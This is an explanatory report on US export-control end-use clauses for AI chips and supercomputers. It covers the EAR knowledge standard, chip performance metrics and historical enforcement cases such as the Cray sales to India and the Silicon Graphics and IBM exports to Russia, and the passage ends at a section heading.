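# End-use clauses on AI chip exports for supercomputing and model training

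## How United States export law controls the use of a product

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Most of them depend on the product and its destination country. An end-use clause requires a licence because of what someone will do with the product, even if the seller could otherwise ship it without one. Since October 2022, BIS has applied end-use clauses to supercomputers in China, to the training of AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and to overseas data centres that rent computing power to such companies.

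### One shipment of AI servers

Take an invented sale. A manufacturer in Texas has an order for 100 servers from a cloud provider in Japan, a company that rents out computing power. Each server holds eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that AI developers use in large numbers. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the manufacturer's obligations depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (BIS adds a fifth fact, about conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project, which has little bearing on this sale.)

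Items are classified by their place on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number. In a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, BIS (2025) gave 3A090.a and 4A090.a as codes for advanced chips and the equipment that contains them, and 5A992.z as a code for some servers. Goods that fall under the EAR but are not on the list are classified as EAR99. A manufacturer may classify its own servers, but if it chooses the wrong code, any licence requirement for the correct code still applies.

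For most listed goods, the seller then looks up the destination on a chart, where an X against the country means a licence is needed. BIS handles AI chips in a separate section with its own list of places. A shipment to China needs a licence. Since 19 November 2026, BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has also required one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule exempts US-headquartered companies if the seller meets reporting conditions. Japan is on neither list, so the manufacturer doesn't need to apply for a licence because of the destination.

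The buyer's identity might trigger a licence requirement. If the cloud provider has its headquarters or a parent company in China, the manufacturer needs a licence even though the servers are going to Japan. That requirement dates from November 2023. After companies asked whether it was still in force, BIS confirmed that it was in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Suppose, though, that this provider is Japanese-owned and has a clean record.

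The remaining factor is how the servers will be used. If the provider plans to rent them to Japanese hospitals for reading scans, the manufacturer can ship them. If the provider plans to rent all 100 to an AI developer in Beijing, and the manufacturer knows this, the manufacturer needs a licence under the November 2026 rule, even though the servers, the address and the buyer are the same.

### Why officials call part 744 a catch-all

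Part 744 of the EAR contains the rules on uses and users. *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, describes a catch-all control as one that imposes a licence requirement for particular users or uses when the classification and destination of the goods would not. An exporter who finds no licence requirement after checking the Commerce Control List and the Country Chart therefore still needs to check who will use the goods and for what.

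Some catch-alls are very wide. The nuclear one covers every item subject to the EAR, so a seller needs a licence even for an ordinary EAR99 pump if the seller knows it will go into a nuclear explosives programme. The AI clauses are narrower, covering only particular classes of chips, computers and related goods. Licence exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying for a licence, are generally unavailable for either kind.

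An end-use clause also depends more on the seller's knowledge than a product control does. A shipment of H100s to China needs a licence whatever the seller believed about the chips. In BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, the text of section 744.23 as of February 2025, the supercomputer clause applies when the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time of the export or transfer. A seller who had no knowledge of that use until a month after delivery has not broken the clause by shipping. But a separate prohibition bars anyone from going ahead with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, so supplying spare parts or repairs for the same servers could then become a problem.

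### What counts as knowledge

"Knowledge" has a wider meaning in the EAR than in conversation. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* starts with positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is "substantially certain to occur". The Texas manufacturer has this kind of knowledge if the Japanese provider's purchase order lists a supercomputing centre in China as the installation site.

Knowledge of a circumstance, as BIS defines it, also includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". For example, the manufacturer might learn that the provider has only one large customer, the developer in Beijing, and that the order matches the capacity this developer has just agreed to rent. Even if nobody has told the manufacturer who will use the servers, it has knowledge if it understands that the developer very probably will.

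BIS can hold sellers responsible when they deliberately avoid learning the facts. For example, a sales manager might hear a rumour about the Beijing customer and tell staff to delete the question about customers from the order form. Under the definition, officials can infer awareness from this "willful avoidance of facts". They can also infer it from a seller's conscious disregard of known facts, such as when the seller files and ignores an email that names the customer. The BIS policy statement calls deliberate avoidance self-blinding and forbids it.

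BIS treats avoidance or disregard of facts as evidence of awareness, not as a separate kind of knowledge. A careless seller who never suspected anything and never asked is therefore a harder case. BIS lists "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, and lawyers usually take that phrase to cover what a sensible person would have worked out, but the rest of the definition concerns what the seller was actually aware of. BIS also doesn't put a percentage on "high probability". The warning signs that BIS calls red flags partly reduce this uncertainty, because a seller who sees one and does nothing will have difficulty claiming ignorance.

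### Transfers, embargoed countries, lists and letters

Each party in a chain of sales has its own knowledge, and the party nearest the use tends to have the most. BIS can reach later parties because the EAR covers not only the first shipment out of the United States but also reexports from one foreign country to another and in-country transfers, which BIS defines as "a change in end use or end user" within one country. If the Japanese provider does rent its servers to hospitals at first, then signs the Beijing developer a year later, it will need a licence under the November 2026 rule even though the servers stay in the same racks in Osaka. The manufacturer, which shipped in good faith, is not involved.

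Before that rule, the provider could point to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through remote access was not subject to the EAR. Under remote access, a customer uses chips over a network and never receives them. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and reads the new rule as narrowing the old position without entirely overturning it.

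All of these rules refer to "D:5 countries". Country Group D:5 is the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the group's "China" includes Hong Kong for export purposes. Macau has a separate status, so BIS usually writes "D:5 or Macau". The supercomputer clause applies only if the machine is in, or on its way to, one of these countries. The rules on buyers and cloud customers depend on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts.

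BIS can also name particular parties on its Entity List. The list contains foreign persons and addresses that officials reasonably believe to be involved in, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on it. Tongele and colleagues explain that each entry sets out which goods need a licence and how strictly BIS will judge applications, and that the licence requirement applies when any party to a transaction is on the list. Sellers can check the list far more easily than they can apply an end-use clause, since a name search takes minutes. However, the list will not include a company that officials have not yet noticed or one set up last month.

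In an is-informed letter, BIS tells a seller that a specific export needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will go to a forbidden use. Under section 744.23, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give this notice. The notice can be oral, but a written version must follow within two working days. Once notified, the seller can no longer argue about what it knew. The ordinary end-use clause still applies to sellers that have received no letter.

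BIS can control exports of the H100, even though the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces it, because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item can fall under the EAR when it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or when it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is a product of US technology. Advanced chip factories depend on American design software and machines, so the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip, including those of foreign designers. The rule has further conditions on the type of product and its destination, but for advanced computing chips it applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope in November 2026. Foreign-made goods can also fall under the EAR if they contain more than a minimum share of controlled US parts.

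### Measuring a chip

A chip's speed is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the numbers it processes. A computer stores each number in a fixed count of bits. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen decimal digits, and a 16-bit number holds about three. Weather models and simulations of nuclear weapons often need 64 bits. For AI models, 16 bits are enough, and a chip can process many more 16-bit numbers in the same time. Engineers measure speed in floating-point operations per second, and a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 0.99 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic and about 0.07 in 64-bit. This is why the EAR definition of a supercomputer, which the accounting firm KPMG quotes, sets separate thresholds for 64-bit and 32-bit petaflops.

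For AI chips BIS uses a different yardstick, total processing performance (TPP), which puts all precisions on one scale:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations, hence the 2. Nvidia's published speeds already count both, so for an H100 one can simply multiply: 989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, and the answer is the same. At 64 bits it comes to only about 4,300, but BIS goes by the highest figure. (Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which depend on skipping zeros in the data. BIS does not count those.)

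BIS rewrote 3A090, the main chip entry, in October 2023 through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). The rewrite brought any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more under 3A090.a, along with some slower chips that have high performance for their area. An H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual figures, so the 800 chips in the Texas order total about 12.7 million, just above the 12 million at which the November 2026 clause on data centres begins to apply. TPP measures what the hardware could do at full speed, so an official cannot use it to determine what work the chips are doing.

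### Training and inference

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these parameters. The developer feeds in data, measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a large model, this process repeats for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference is using the finished model to answer questions, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

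The same H100 can do both, and an operator can switch it from one to the other with a change of software. For export law the difference can still decide whether a licence is necessary. The May 2025 policy statement from BIS is about training. The rule of November 2026 restricts access to large amounts of computing power, and in explaining it BIS mentions both "training or running" advanced models. (That rule speaks of "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's vocabulary.)

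### Finding out the use, and acting on a breach

The effect of an end-use clause depends first on whether the seller can find out how the product is used. The Texas manufacturer can read the order, ask who the provider's customers are and look up who owns them. Once the servers are running in Osaka, it sees very little unless its contract provides for more. The cloud provider can learn more from its accounts, invoices and usage records, though a customer with something to hide can rent through an intermediary.

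If a manufacturer in Texas breaches an end-use rule, BIS can pursue civil or criminal penalties. Against a foreign company with no American business, it usually uses the Entity List, which cuts off future supplies. BIS says it may also list foreign parties that train models for military or weapons uses in D:5 countries, even if they have broken no rule. Officials must first learn of the use, and one method is an end-use check, a visit to confirm where goods are and who has them. If a check fails because nobody can find the company or the host government will not cooperate, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List. Sellers then cannot use licence exceptions for that company, and a long failure may lead to an Entity List entry, according to Tongele and colleagues. A visit to Osaka would show whether 100 servers were in their racks, but would be much less likely to show whose model was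 running on them.

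## How earlier supercomputer exports were policed

In the 1980s the United States was already trying to control what foreign buyers did with American supercomputers. The same machine could forecast a monsoon or simulate a nuclear explosion. Cray Research, an American company, had brought out the first in the mid-1970s, and Japanese companies could build them by the early 1980s. According to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998), the "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" of 1984 covered sales to every country except the United States, Japan and Canada. American manufacturers negotiated with a group of agencies headed by the Commerce Department, following informal guidelines. CoCom, the Western allies' export-control committee, already restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson,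 2006) explains that the 1984 plan added controls on sales to non-Communist countries.

Officials also worried about who used the supercomputers that stayed in the country. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985) summarises a secret meeting in August 1985 at which an under secretary told other agencies that Japan had refused about three dozen visas to keep citizens of embargoed countries away from its supercomputers. American manufacturers complained that Japan let its own companies sell in markets that were closed to American ones.

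Johnston judges that the system worked until the mid to late 1980s, mostly because supercomputers were hard to acquire or use in secret. They were huge, few existed, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help for years after the purchase.

### Safeguard plans and the Crays for India

A safeguard plan was a set of promises that the buyer signed as a condition of the export licence. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* contains a standard version from after April 2006, which is later than the Indian sales below but shows how detailed the promises could become. The buyer agrees to keep the computer in a secure building, watch it round the clock and give passwords only to people whose work fits the licence. Software on the machine records who uses it. The buyer's security staff read these logs, keep them for at least two years, inspect programs where necessary and remove any that break the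 conditions. US officials may also inspect on short notice and analyse the programs.

The standard plan also banned remote "computational access" without permission. BIS defined this as the ability to create, load or execute a program. A scientist submitting code from another city had such access, but a bank clerk entering transactions into an approved program did not. Most commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate.

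The United States limited the power of India's first Cray supercomputer and monitored its use. India had asked for the two-processor XMP-24, but in October 1987 the United States agreed to sell it the single-processor XMP-14 for monsoon research. The deal was worth $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The following month, a minister said in a written answer in the Rajya Sabha (1987) that the two models had identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs. The machine went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi, where it remained under direct US security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*.

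There is some evidence that the access rules worked. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites a Times of India report that Indian aeronautical engineers asked to use the weather service's Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and were turned away. Cray presented the episode as proof that its safeguards were sound. It shows that the centre refused people who were open about what they wanted, but not whether the safeguards would have stopped a forecaster with a valid password from running a mislabelled program.

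Tech Monitor reported that the US government required round-the-clock camera surveillance of a new Cray supercomputer at the Hong Kong Observatory and limited access to a handful of officers with security clearance. The rules barred even the observatory's senior scientific officer for weather forecasting from using the machine.

A machine with many users was harder to police. When US agencies argued over selling a Cray supercomputer and some smaller computers to Israel, one official who opposed the sale said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. The company Cray argued that a bomb designer would not risk exposing secret data on an open network. The Energy Department came to support selling the Cray but opposed the smaller machines, reasoning that scientists working on a bomb would be less likely to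 get caught if they had their own computer.

India pulled out of a second sale in December 1992, after US officials had spent two years arguing about how to keep the computer away from nuclear and missile work. Cray had already built the $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. By then India had also spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray, and India could use it for any purpose. A Cray executive complained that Washington had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy had been proved right, since India had been forced to build its own machine.

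### The 1996 rules

By the 1990s the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It counted an operation on 64-bit numbers in full and one on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds, then combined the scores of all the processors. The rating described a machine's theoretical capability and did not measure how fast it ran a particular program.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the rules depended on the customer. Civilian buyers could receive computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the limit for military buyers and weapons programmes was 2,000. An American company could therefore ship a 4,000-MTOPS machine to a Russian bank without a licence, but needed one to ship it to a Russian weapons laboratory.

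The exporter had to work out which kind of customer it had. *Export Controls* (1998), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that some officials and people in the industry doubted that companies had enough information to do this, particularly about customers in China. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, though GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole fall.

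### Silicon Graphics and IBM in Russia

In September 1996 Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, shipped four machines worth $650,000 without a licence to a laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main centres for designing nuclear warheads. According to Silicon Graphics (1997), the buyer had said it would use them to model radioactive water pollution and the atmosphere, and to study nuclear power plant safety. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* put the machines' top speed, with extra processors, at 4.4 billion operations a second, or 4,400 MTOPS. At that speed, whether an export needed a licence depended entirely on the customer and its work.

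A Silicon Graphics vice president told the Wisconsin Project that the company had not known Chelyabinsk-70 was a nuclear site. The company could easily have checked this in a guide that Commerce published for exporters in 1995, which gave the site's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and listed no civilian products. Around the time of the sale, the White House turned down licence requests from Hewlett-Packard and IBM for similar orders from the same laboratory. Silicon Graphics' chief executive conceded that the company had made errors of judgment "by not asking the right questions prior to the sale".

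Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges in 2003, more than six years after the shipment. BIS announced a criminal fine of $1 million and a civil penalty of $182,000, which also covered illegal exports to Israel and missing reports on other sales. BIS suspended a three-year ban on the company's exports to Russia, provided it committed no further violations there. The company had admitted exporting to a nuclear laboratory in breach of the rules, so the case did not depend on knowing what the laboratory had run.

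According to the Justice Department's account, reprinted in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), IBM's Moscow subsidiary opened talks in early 1995 with agents for Arzamas-16, one of Russia's two main warhead laboratories. The subsidiary knew that the laboratory did research on nuclear explosives. IBM applied to the Commerce Department for a licence in February 1996. It also needed a licence from Germany, where the computer was, but Germany refused in May.

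That same month the subsidiary started negotiating with Ofort, an affiliate of the laboratory's agent, over a network of smaller computers. It arranged for Arzamas-16 staff to see such a network running at a Japanese government site. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers and two high-speed switches for about $1.5 million, knowing they were meant for the laboratory. A truck took them there from the Netherlands in early October, about two weeks before Commerce told IBM that it would not grant the original licence. An IBM employee helped install them. A seventeenth computer, worth about $600,000, followed in February 1997.

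According to court papers cited in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998), the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters that the machines were for oil field research. Prosecutors cleared the parent company of wrongdoing. The subsidiary paid the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million and the maximum civil penalty of $171,000, about four times its revenue from the sales. The Commerce Department suspended a two-year export ban. Russia refused to return the computers and did not move 16 of them from the laboratory to a civilian computing centre in the same town until 1999, according to *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* in Arms Control Today.

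The public learned about the intended use in January 1997, when Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, announced that his ministry had acquired the American machines. Arms Control Today reports that he planned to use the IBM computers to keep the nuclear arsenal safe and reliable. According to the Wisconsin Project, he went further and said Russia would use the Silicon Graphics machines to design warheads by simulating explosions.

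### Visits after shipment

Congress responded to the sales to Russia and similar sales to China in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify Commerce before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If Commerce, Defense, State, Energy or the arms control agency objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Commerce also had to visit every such computer after it arrived, whether or not it had needed a licence.

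The advance notices let officials use information that sellers lacked. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) covers 938 notices from about the first thirteen months. Agencies let 828 of the sales proceed and required licence applications for 101. Of those, Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in practice blocked those exports. Nine of the 101 involved customers who had already received American computers without a licence.

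In the act's first year, companies exported 390 computers that required a visit, and Commerce completed 104 visits. It had visited only one of the 191 computers in China. China did not allow the visits before June 1998. Under an agreement reached that month, it accepted them only for sales that met certain conditions, and 82 later shipments did not meet them. Commerce rated all 104 completed visits favourable. Another check, still unfinished, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

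Inspectors were supposed to record the computer's serial number, look for upgrades, ask who had remote access and why, and note whether security seemed too strict for a business. But a visit mainly confirmed that the computer was there. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO in 1998 that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used and that the inspectors, who had no computer-specific training, could not tell. Experts could find out by examining the machine's internal data, but this was expensive and very intrusive. Commerce officials said that they no longer reviewed computer logs, made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded monitoring as the exporter's job, so the government did little to check that the strictest promises in the safeguard plans were kept.

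GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined checks on all dual-use goods, not only computers. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern and completed checks on 428 of them, about 6 percent. It rated 82 percent of the checks favourable, including 62 in which no agent had seen the item. In 104 of the 428 checks, agents went to the importer's office instead of the user's, but they still rated 57 of these favourable. Of 25 companies that Commerce had checked and GAO later contacted, nine said that officials had not asked about the licence conditions, and only five had a copy of them.

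About two-thirds of the agents who answered GAO's survey said that conditions on digital computers were easy to check, which seems to contradict the laboratory officials. The two groups may have had different checks in mind, since an agent can see whether a computer has moved or gained processors, and can ask who has an account, without knowing what its programs calculate. GAO described one thorough check, in which government engineers spent a day studying some chip-making tools, then inspected them in China and concluded that the user had kept to the conditions.

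Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations on training and on telling users in writing what conditions applied to them, but objected that GAO expected too much of the visits. Its officials also said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a visit. BIS still makes these visits, now usually called end-use checks.

### Faster chips and higher thresholds

Each threshold soon covered computers that nobody had meant to control. In the early 1990s the supercomputer controls started at 195 MTOPS, and by 1993 they were catching ordinary engineering workstations. Washington proposed 2,000 that year, but Japan would go no higher than 1,500. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace the later increases for third-tier countries:

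| Change announced | Civilian buyers needed a licence above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The last increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. One Itanium scored 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them scored about 190,000. Most new desktop computers in 2001 ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, according to the 2003 edition of *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. Under the original terms of the 1998 act, officials would have had to inspect desktops in Chinese offices. Congress had avoided this in 1999 by letting the threshold for visits rise with the one for notices. Commerce still had a backlog of about 700 inspections by January 2002, some of them for computers it no longer controlled.

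Officials disagreed about how far to relax the controls. The 1996 thresholds relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers below 7,000 MTOPS would soon be too common to control. GAO found no evidence in the study for that conclusion, and its own survey suggested that third-tier countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The study made a stronger point about clustering, which means linking many cheap computers to work on one problem. A buyer could order machines that were each below the threshold and connect them later. GAO asked US agencies for cases of buyers secretly upgrading American machines past the limit, and they produced none.

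In December 2005 the United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser successor to CoCom, adopted a new measure called adjusted peak performance. It is the sum, over all the processors in a computer, of

weight × (trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second)

where the weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The unit is the weighted teraflop. A thousand ordinary processors that each perform 0.01 trillion operations a second would score 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 3 weighted teraflops. Shorter numbers count for nothing, so the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI does not raise the score at all.

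These measures applied to complete computers, while the chips inside them became easier to buy. In January 2003 the Bush administration lifted most controls on general-purpose microprocessors but kept a licence requirement for military uses and users in countries such as China and Russia. This requirement was an end-use clause on chips, and it came nearly twenty years before the one on supercomputers.

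### The 2015 listings

China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, built two of the world's fastest supercomputers largely from American chips. Tianhe-1A, completed in 2010, used Intel and Nvidia processors. Tianhe-2 used tens of thousands of Intel chips and led the world ranking from June 2013. In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply more chips for particular Chinese supercomputer projects, then refused Intel's application for one.

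In February 2015 BIS added the university to the Entity List, along with the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin that housed its machines. BIS said it believed Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 were being used in nuclear explosive activities. Suppliers then needed a licence to send these four organisations anything subject to the EAR, whatever its intended use. They no longer had to judge whether a centre that also served universities and companies was running weapons codes.

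In June 2016 a faster Chinese supercomputer, built with Chinese processors, took first place in the world ranking. It was housed at a national centre in Wuxi, and BIS did not list the centre until 2021. The university kept buying under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, which BIS added to the university's entry in 2019. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, later pleaded guilty over sales to the university under yet another alias.

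## The October 2022 clause on supercomputers in China

In October 2022 BIS added an end-use clause that applies to any large enough supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. The Entity List entries of 2015 had not stopped suppliers from equipping Chinese supercomputers whose owners BIS had not listed. The clause is paragraph (a)(1) of section 744.23 of the EAR, and BIS issued it in the same rule as its first controls on AI chips.

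BIS (2022) gave mainly military reasons. China was quickly developing exascale supercomputers, which reach at least 1,000 petaflops, and had announced plans to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to BIS, China was using advanced computers to speed up military planning and decisions, improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and refine calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also objected to China's use of AI to monitor its citizens.

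A year later, BIS (2023) wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian research and industry to the armed forces, had made it much harder for officials and exporters to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes. This may be why the clause applies regardless of what the supercomputer calculates. A seller has to consider how big the machine is and where it will be located.

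BIS already controlled sales to China's best-known supercomputing centres by name, through the Entity List. The 2022 rule also extended the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations on that list, including seven national supercomputing centres, to more foreign-made goods. BIS expected section 744.23, which also has clauses on chip factories, to produce only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on advanced chips and computers.

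### Items, activities, place and knowledge

The clause applies to chips and computers under certain classification codes. Some of these codes cover products that already need a licence for China. Others (3A991, 4A994 and 5A992) include ordinary processors and computers, and mass-market goods with encryption, such as laptops. A seller can normally ship these to China without a licence, but needs one if it knows that even a single processor will go into a supercomputer there. Code 3A991 also includes fairly fast chips that fall short of 3A090, the main AI chip entry. Nvidia later designed its H20 to stay below the 3A090 limits, which is why the clause became part of the dispute over that chip.

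The clause's list of covered items does not include 3A090, so the clause doesn't apply to an H100 sold as a bare chip. The seller still needs a licence for China under the ordinary chip control. The clause does apply to servers under 5A992, including those that contain AI chips. It adds the most restriction to hardware that a seller could otherwise ship without a licence.

The covered activities are the development, production, operation, installation, maintenance checks, repair, overhaul and refurbishing of a supercomputer. The clause also covers parts for other equipment that will end up in the supercomputer. BIS gave the example of a chip for a server that will be installed in a supercomputer, so a chip maker cannot avoid the clause by selling only to server companies.

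Several companies asked BIS about the limits of the clause. One asked about equipment for a supercomputer manufacturer's office network. BIS agreed that the clause does not apply if nobody uses the equipment for a listed activity, but told exporters to check how the network relates to such activities. It also agreed that merely reselling a supercomputer is not a listed activity, though a reseller who knows of a violation could still break another rule.

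BIS's reply on stand-alone data storage contradicts itself. BIS first says that the clause does not control storage because it is neither a computer nor a component of one, then says that storage is a component for the purposes of the clause. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) describes a component as something useful only together with a finished item, which doesn't settle whether storage is one. Since BIS opened its reply by disagreeing with a company that wanted storage left out, a cautious seller would assume that the clause applies.

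The clause also covers supercomputers destined for a D:5 country or Macau, so it applies to a factory in Taiwan that assembles a machine for delivery to Shenzhen, even before the machine leaves the factory.

Each of the listed activities involves a supercomputer, so the seller presumably has to know that the machine will reach the size in the definition, or that it very probably will. Knowing that a customer runs a data centre would not be enough. BIS told companies to evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business, and encouraged them to collect end-use statements without expecting one from every computer user in China. It also added two red flags to its guidance. One is a customer known to develop or make products for companies in D:5 countries that are involved with supercomputers. The other is a customer that has indicated it intends to build a supercomputer in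 one of those countries.

The seller's knowledge can also determine whether a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR. BIS wrote a separate foreign direct product rule for supercomputers because factories outside the United States make many of the parts. Under this rule, an ordinary foreign chip made with certain US technology or equipment becomes subject to the EAR when the seller knows that it will go into a Chinese supercomputer, though the same chip might be outside the EAR if sold to a washing machine manufacturer.

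### Licences and repairs

The lack of licence exceptions matters most for repairs. Exporters can ordinarily send some controlled replacement parts to China without applying for a licence, but they have to apply if the part is for a supercomputer. One commenter asked BIS to allow exceptions for equipment that companies had lawfully exported before October 2022. BIS refused, reasoning that supercomputers depend on a supply of parts and that it no longer supported the use of such equipment in China. The operator of a machine bought legally in 2019 therefore cannot count on replacing failed American processors.

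When a seller applies for a license, BIS presumes denial if the buyer is Chinese or from another D:5 country. It presumes approval for end users headquartered in the United States or in a group of allied and partner countries, unless a company from a D:5 country or Macau owns most of the business. A German car maker with a large computer in Shanghai would qualify for the presumption of approval.

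BIS reviews some other applications case by case, including those where an uncontrolled foreign product can serve the same purpose, and does the same for most of the listed AI hardware except the most powerful data-centre chips. On its face, this gives a mid-range AI server a better chance of a licence than an ordinary processor, unless the applicant for the processor can show that a foreign substitute exists.

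### Changes since 2022

The clause at first applied only to supercomputers in China. BIS added Macau in January 2023. It explained in the Federal Register that goods might be diverted from Macau to China and that China had invested heavily in a special economic zone for semiconductors there. From 17 November 2023, the clause applied to all D:5 countries.

BIS amended section 744.23 again in April 2024, December 2024 and January 2025. The December amendment was part of *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The January amendment was part of *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a plan for worldwide licensing of AI chips that BIS never enforced. In February 2025 the supercomputer clause still covered the same places and activities as in November 2023.

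In November 2026 BIS put its clause on overseas data centres in a new section, 744.24. The November rule amends part 744 and the part of the EAR that contains the definitions, but neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions a change to the supercomputer clause or the definition of a supercomputer. When BIS set conditions in January 2026 for licensing some AI chips to China, one condition was that its existing end-use controls did not prohibit the sale (Federal Register, 2026).

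### How many H100s make a supercomputer

The EAR defines a supercomputer as a computing system that has, within 41,600 cubic feet, a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision.

The number of chips depends on which part of the H100 does the arithmetic. Its ordinary cores handle all kinds of calculations, while its tensor cores are specialised circuits that multiply grids of numbers much faster. Nvidia's data sheet gives separate speeds for each, in teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop). For 64-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores, each chip provides 67 teraflops, so reaching 100,000 teraflops takes 1,493 chips, rounded up. The table uses the fastest version of the H100.

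| Type of arithmetic | Speed of one H100 | Threshold | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, ordinary cores | 34 teraflops | 100 petaflops | 2,942 |
| 64-bit, tensor cores | 67 teraflops | 100 petaflops | 1,493 |
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 67 teraflops | 200 petaflops | 2,986 |
| TF32, tensor cores | about 495 teraflops | 200 petaflops | 405 |

TF32 is a format that Nvidia created for AI. It stores each number in 32 bits but uses only 19 of them when multiplying, so it probably doesn't count as the "single-precision (32-bit)" arithmetic in the definition. If BIS did count TF32, about 50 servers would count as a supercomputer. The TF32 speed shown is the one without skipped zeros.

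The definition refers to maximum theoretical capacity, so the best figure for the threshold is 1,493 chips, or 187 servers with eight chips each. The 100 servers in the Texas manufacturer's order would come to about 54 petaflops, roughly the theoretical speed of Tianhe-2. Two such orders in one hall in China would meet the definition of a supercomputer.

### The limit on floor space

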